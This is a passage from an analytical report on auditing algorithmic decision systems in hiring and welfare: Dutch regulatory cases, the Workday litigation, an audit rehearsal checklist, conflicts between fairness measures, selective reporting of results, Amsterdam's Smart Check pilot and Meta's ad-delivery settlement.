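Parts of the case would be harder to bring today. The claim about college default rates relied partly on federal lending rules whose effects test for disparate impact ended in July 2026, although the attorney general also brought it under the state's consumer protection law. The claim about inaccurate notices doesn't depend on disparate impact, so it would be just as strong now.

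### Two Dutch inspections

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so no authority has inspected a hiring system's file under them. The closest European examples come from data protection law.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated how the tax administration handled childcare benefits and found that in 2018 the administration still held records of the dual nationality of 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years earlier. The administration had also used applicants' nationality as an indicator in a system that flagged applications as risky. In December 2021 the authority fined it €2.75 million. An inspector can find this kind of indicator in the list of a model's inputs, without calculating selection rates.

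DUO, the Dutch agency for student grants, used a risk score based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home to decide which students to check for fraud. It had no data on ethnicity, so DUO couldn't tell from its own files whether the score affected some ethnic groups more than others. The non-profit Algorithm Audit turned to Statistics Netherlands, which could match students to their families' countries of origin and release only group totals. The totals showed that students with a non-European migration background were more likely to get a high risk score. In November 2024 the Data Protection Authority concluded that the method was discriminatory and that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria. A regulator might be able to arrange such a match for another audit, though a private employer probably couldn't.

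### Workday: records in different hands

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have had more trouble getting records than the Massachusetts investigators did. In May 2026, the court refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. The plaintiffs had already subpoenaed some other companies, but Maatman and colleagues report that some of these had told them to get the data from Workday. The judge could only encourage everyone to cooperate.

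Houston Harbaugh reports that the same order protected the code and results of Workday's bias tests as well as the data. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, and the plaintiffs argued that this waived the privilege. The judge disagreed, because mentioning that tests exist doesn't disclose them. A vendor can therefore advertise its testing and still withhold the results, so customers should give such claims little weight unless the vendor also shares the results.

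In its November 2026 filings, Workday raises the more basic question of who used the software. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argues that each customer enables and configures the disputed features, and that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. Even if these figures are right, they don't show that the features had no effect, because people rejected by either group of employers will report rejection. To measure an effect, an expert would need the rejection rates for both groups and a record of when each employer enabled each feature.

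### A rehearsal for the CV screener

The employer can test its own file before an examiner does. Someone who neither chose nor runs the screener should send the staff the ten requests below and give them ten days to answer. Earnest gets the same amount of time to respond if the attorney general suspects a breach of the settlement. Lawyers should decide beforehand which tests are privileged.

| Request | File that answers it | Signs of an inadequate answer |
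|---|---|---|
| 1. List every model version, feature and cut-off you used this year, with dates. | Model inventory and configuration history | Only the current version; the vendor's release dates instead of the employer's dates of use |
| 2. Give us everyone who applied for one job, including people the software never scored. | Careers website export and decision log | The two totals differ and nobody can explain why |
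| 3. Recalculate the impact ratio of 0.979 while we watch. | Stored predictions and script for test R-118 | A slide or chart; a similar figure from another release |
| 4. Show us every fairness test of release 4.2. | Signed test reports, or a list of those withheld as privileged | Only good results; gaps in the report numbers |
| 5. Why did the vendor choose demographic parity, and what did it reject? | Technical documentation and results for the 40 candidate models | Reasons first written after the request arrived |
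| 6. How do you know applicants' sex and race? | Description of the demographic data, with response rates | Answers and guesses in one column; no count of unknowns |
| 7. Explain the rejection of applicant DEN-04417. | Log entry, stored CV, model version and notice | A stock phrase such as "not a good match" |
| 8. Prove that recruiters make the decisions. | Overrides with reasons, and records of who opened each CV | A policy document; no overrides in six months |
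| 9. Who chose and paid your auditor, and what could the auditor see? | Contract, independence statement and list of data supplied | The vendor arranged everything and the employer has only the summary |
| 10. What did you do after your last bad result or complaint? | Dated record of the decision, the repair and the new test | A closed ticket with no new test |

Whoever runs the rehearsal should choose the job in request 2 and the applicant in request 7 without warning, because staff who know the case in advance can repair that record and no others.

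When staff find that a record is missing, they should write a note, dated that day, stating what is missing, why, and what they have changed so that it won't happen again. They may add what they remember of an old decision if they label it as a recollection. If they recreate the original document and give it the original date, they create false evidence.

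## Why a complete file can still fail to show that a system is fair

Suppose the employer passes the rehearsal. Its log includes every applicant, the stored predictions reproduce every published figure, and each test report is dated and signed. An examiner can be confident about what the CV screener did and how the vendor tested it, but even accurate records may not show whether the screener is fair.

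### When fairness measures conflict

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply. In group A, 60 are qualified, and in group B, 40 are. The model recommends 50 people from each group and always picks qualified applicants first.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| True positive rate | 50 of 60 (83%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| False positive rate | 0 of 40 (0%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
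| Qualified, of those selected | 50 of 50 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The impact ratio is 1.0, the best possible result in a New York audit. Yet ten qualified people in group A miss out on interviews, while ten unqualified people in group B get them. The model could avoid both kinds of error by recommending exactly the 100 qualified applicants. Its true and false positive rates would then be equal across groups, but it would select 60% of group A and 40% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.67.

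No adjustment can remove this conflict. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the gap between their selection rates is:

(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalized odds, the gap between the groups' selection rates is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the model selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, which would make it useless. So when the shares differ, a useful model can't satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

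Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) derived a similar result for the last row of the table. When the shares differ, a model can't have the same true positive rate, the same false positive rate and the same proportion of qualified people among those it selects in both groups, unless it never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) proved a version for scores. If people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, the groups must differ in the average score of their qualified people, their unqualified people, or both, unless the shares are equal or prediction is perfect.

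The vendor therefore has to choose a measure, and the right choice depends on why 60 people are qualified in one group and 40 in the other. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) argues that a measure can never replace the legal test for discrimination. Dutch and EU law, like Title VII, lets an employer justify a disparity. The practice that causes it must be a suitable and necessary means to a legitimate aim, and it isn't necessary if a less discriminatory alternative would cost only slightly more or work only slightly less well.

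In one of Weerts' examples, differences in experience explain most of the gap between a CV screener's selection rates for men and women, much as differences in where people apply might explain the gap in PwC's table. The employer still has to show that the job requires the experience. Weerts also interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. They found this weighing of interests among the hardest parts of their work, and several thought developers shouldn't have to do it.

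Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that organisations declare before deployment which causes of a gap they consider acceptable, so that they can't invent a justification later. Their method then measures only the effect of the unacceptable causes. But the result depends heavily on the declaration. In a simulation with deliberate discrimination against women, the measure fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when the declared diagram of causes left out the direct effect of gender.

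### Reporting the best result

A file can also mislead if someone chooses which accurate results to report after seeing them. Suppose a model selects 50% of men and 37.5% of women in the long run, so its true impact ratio is 0.75. The vendor tests it on data from five customers, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. Each test has about a 35% chance of producing a ratio of at least 0.8, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 88%. The vendor could report only the best result in good faith, perhaps because that customer's data seemed the most complete.

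The same problem arises in the choice of groups and measures. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares picking out favourable groups to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. It treats switching between measures as a separate kind of misuse. A critic can make the opposite mistake by comparing many groups and taking a chance gap as evidence of unfairness. In 20 independent comparisons between groups that the model treats identically, the chance of at least one "significant" gap at the usual 5% level is 64%.

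Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much the choice of evaluation alone can change a model's fairness score. They trained models on US census data to predict who had public health insurance, and evaluated each model in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they compared all racial groups or only white people with everyone else, whether they left out certain groups, and which places or people they covered. Each score was the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, from 0 (equal) to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation and 0 in another.

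Tiny groups probably explain many of these extreme figures. The smallest of the nine racial categories included only about 0.01% of the people. Even so, a reader who saw only one of the 28 results could not have known how unusual it was.

Trying many models is often worthwhile. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that equally accurate models can differ in their disparities, so a developer who looks for a less discriminatory model can almost certainly find one. But *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites a warning that the improvement may not carry over to new people, and that reporting the improvement measured on the training data invites "D-hacking". This is another reason to test the chosen model on fresh data.

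A test plan written in advance limits these choices. A plan for the screener's next release might look like this.

| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Data | All applications for office jobs from 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Groups | Sex, race and the two combined, with no merging after the results are known |
| Main measure | Women's interview rate divided by men's |
| Second measure | Share of qualified women and men whom the model recommends |
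| Exclusions | Withdrawn applications only, counted by group |
| Result that requires action | A ratio below 0.9, or a gap of more than five percentage points on the second measure |

The vendor should give an outsider a copy of its test plan before January, before any data exist, so that nobody can have seen the results first. The vendor can still run other tests if the report labels them as unplanned. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the results of all reasonable evaluations, which works well alongside a plan.

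The best evidence for fixing a plan in advance comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials found one. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. A fixed plan can't make a poor measure appropriate. Some organisations may also manipulate an audit in ways that don't appear in the official records.

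### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A model can pass well-designed tests and then behave differently in use. This happened with Smart Check, the Amsterdam welfare department's model for deciding which benefit applications to investigate. The main account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures.

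The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The developers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual inputs, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

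A council of benefit recipients and their advocates concluded in March 2022 that the project should stop because it would harm applicants' fundamental rights without adding much value, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research on the city. The developers removed some variables that the council considered discriminatory, including year of birth, and continued the project.

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The results by nationality depended on the measure.

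| Result of the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. That choice still left some unfairness to individuals. The table implies that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the chance of being flagged among applicants who needed no investigation would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants.

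The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. They did the opposite among cases that hadn't deserved it. This almost closed the gap the city had targeted but widened the gap on the fourth measure. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often their cases deserve investigation, but the theorems only rule out equality on all of these measures at once. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together.

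The reweighted model went into a live pilot in 2023 and scored nearly 1,600 applications. The bias changed direction, as the table shows.

| Stage | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex | By parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women | No figure |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30%; non-Western, nearly twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% | Full-time parents |
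| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men | Full-time parents, by a wider margin |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% | Applicants with children |

The city hadn't tested for bias against parents at all. Lighthouse Reports found that gap in the city's data.

The investigation also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the cases that deserved a closer look. One likely cause is that the training data differed from ordinary applications. More than half of the past investigations in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. For example, a model that flags 50% of the cases that deserve investigation and 30% of the others would flag 250 people correctly and 150 wrongly among 1,000 applications if 500 deserved investigation. If only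 70 did, the same model would flag 35 correctly and 279 wrongly. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but it's harder to explain why the bias reversed.

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model seemed to outperform the old method and that wrongful flags had decreased, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to assess, because Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no direct comparison. (The joint investigation says instead that a caseworker reviewed the same applications.)

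The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from 0.93 to 1.62, so chance could explain the difference. The pilot may well have been too small to establish bias in either direction. It also didn't establish that the model was fair. The project manager, Paul de Koning, acknowledged that the city could not rule out discrimination.

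De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but in late November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications by the old method, which the city had found in its own test to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

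The public record is still out of date. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. Yet it still describes the pilot in the present tense and reports that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. That finding predates the pilot, and the entry doesn't include the pilot's results.

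### Biased labels, untested groups and human decisions

Amsterdam judged its model against investigators' opinions, which it admitted were partly subjective. If the labels used to test a model are biased, an unfair model can get a perfect result. Suppose 50 people in each group are truly qualified, but recruiters overrate ten people in group A and underrate ten in group B. A model that recommends exactly the people the recruiters rated as qualified will match every label while repeating the recruiters' bias.

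| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| True positive rate, from the ratings | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, in fact | 50 of 50 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| False positive rate, from the ratings | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate, in fact | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

Measured against the recruiters' ratings, the model satisfies equalized odds perfectly. The only sign of a problem is the unequal selection rates, which the vendor could explain by citing the ratings.

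Weerts describes a real case of a misleading label. A widely used American algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients got lower scores than equally ill white patients, because the health system spent less on Black patients. Checking the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. Predicting something closer to medical need, such as chronic conditions, made the scores less skewed.

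Analysing the labels alone cannot show whether they are valid. A developer also cannot fix biased labels by equalising error rates because, as Weerts points out, nobody knows which past CVs the recruiters misjudged. The employer needs new evidence. It could have several recruiters rate a sample of CVs without names, or interview a small random sample of the applicants the screener rejected. The interviews cost more but show directly how many good applicants the model misses in each group.

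Most files also leave some groups untested, often because demographic data are missing. Even with complete data, groups become small when characteristics are combined. Two sexes, seven racial groups, four age bands and disability or its absence make 112 combinations, so the 2,571 applicants in test R-118 would average about 23 per combination. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off, and that such gaps would be hard to detect. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes software that looks for bias without demographic data. Such software can suggest groups that nobody thought to test, but someone then has to find out who is in them and whether any difference in their treatment is justified.

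People make further decisions after the model produces its score. In Amsterdam, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model. The figures by group concern wrongful flags, so they don't show who lost benefits.

Weerts reports that in the manual step at DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, staff selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or other European origin. A test of the risk score alone would have missed this disparity. People can also introduce bias when they are free to override a score. Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges overrode a lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk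 scores.

### Do audits reduce disparities?

The usual reply to these objections is that records can be useful without proving fairness, because they let people find and challenge errors. Amsterdam's experience supports this. The city's own tests exposed bias in its first model and among its caseworkers, and the pilot's results gave Groot Wassink a reason to stop. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city also released the model and its documentation, and ran the journalists' tests on applicant data that it couldn't legally share. Despite this unusual openness, the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results, though the differences didn't change the main findings.

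Challenges can come very late. DUO used its risk profile from 2012 to 2023, and an audit exposed the discrimination only afterwards. The Dutch government then set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says that people can only really determine discrimination once it has happened. Repayment is a benefit of an audit, but it came after the students had already gone through the checks.

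There is some evidence that publishing bad results makes companies improve their products. In a 2018 audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that face-analysis software from three companies misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a few months later, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit hadn't covered had error rates of 23% and 31% for these women. The second test used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may not extend to other faces.

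New York's hiring law has produced no comparable before-and-after figures, partly because the city has enforced it weakly. The closest evidence about a legal duty comes from advertising. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case over discrimination in who saw housing adverts on its platforms, agreeing to bring each advert's actual audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Under the settlement, the difference is the share of views that would have to move between groups for the two to match. If men and women should each get 50% of the views but get 40% and 60%, the difference is 10%. The difference by race must stay within 10% for 81% of adverts with at least 1,000 views. Meta estimates users' race using BISG.

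Meta pays an outside reviewer to check compliance, but the reviewer works from figures that Meta supplies. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought pairs of identical adverts and declared one of each pair as a housing advert, which switched on Meta's correction system. In all 18 tests by race, the difference was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the adverts that used the system. This probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is.

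Despite this improvement, adverts with Meta's system reached 9.82% fewer people on average across all 36 pairs, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests of one advert, which the researchers expected to reach mainly Black women, the disparity shrank but both groups under comparison saw less of the advert. Imana and colleagues tried dividing the advertising budget between groups instead, and this reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

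Meta could also satisfy the settlement's measure without delivering adverts more fairly. The measure counts views instead of people, so showing an advert once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal treatment. And because every advert counts the same, Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving out the largest 19%. In a sample of political adverts, that 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does either.

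Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which it has no legal target. Imana and colleagues tested this extension with a hair-product advert. Without the system, 60–65% of the advert's audience was Black. That share fell to 43–44% when they declared the advert as housing, but only to 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit advert. In the job and credit tests, the difference from the eligible audience stayed above 10%. The comparison used only one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta's system reduces disparities much more where a regulator can enforce a numerical limit.
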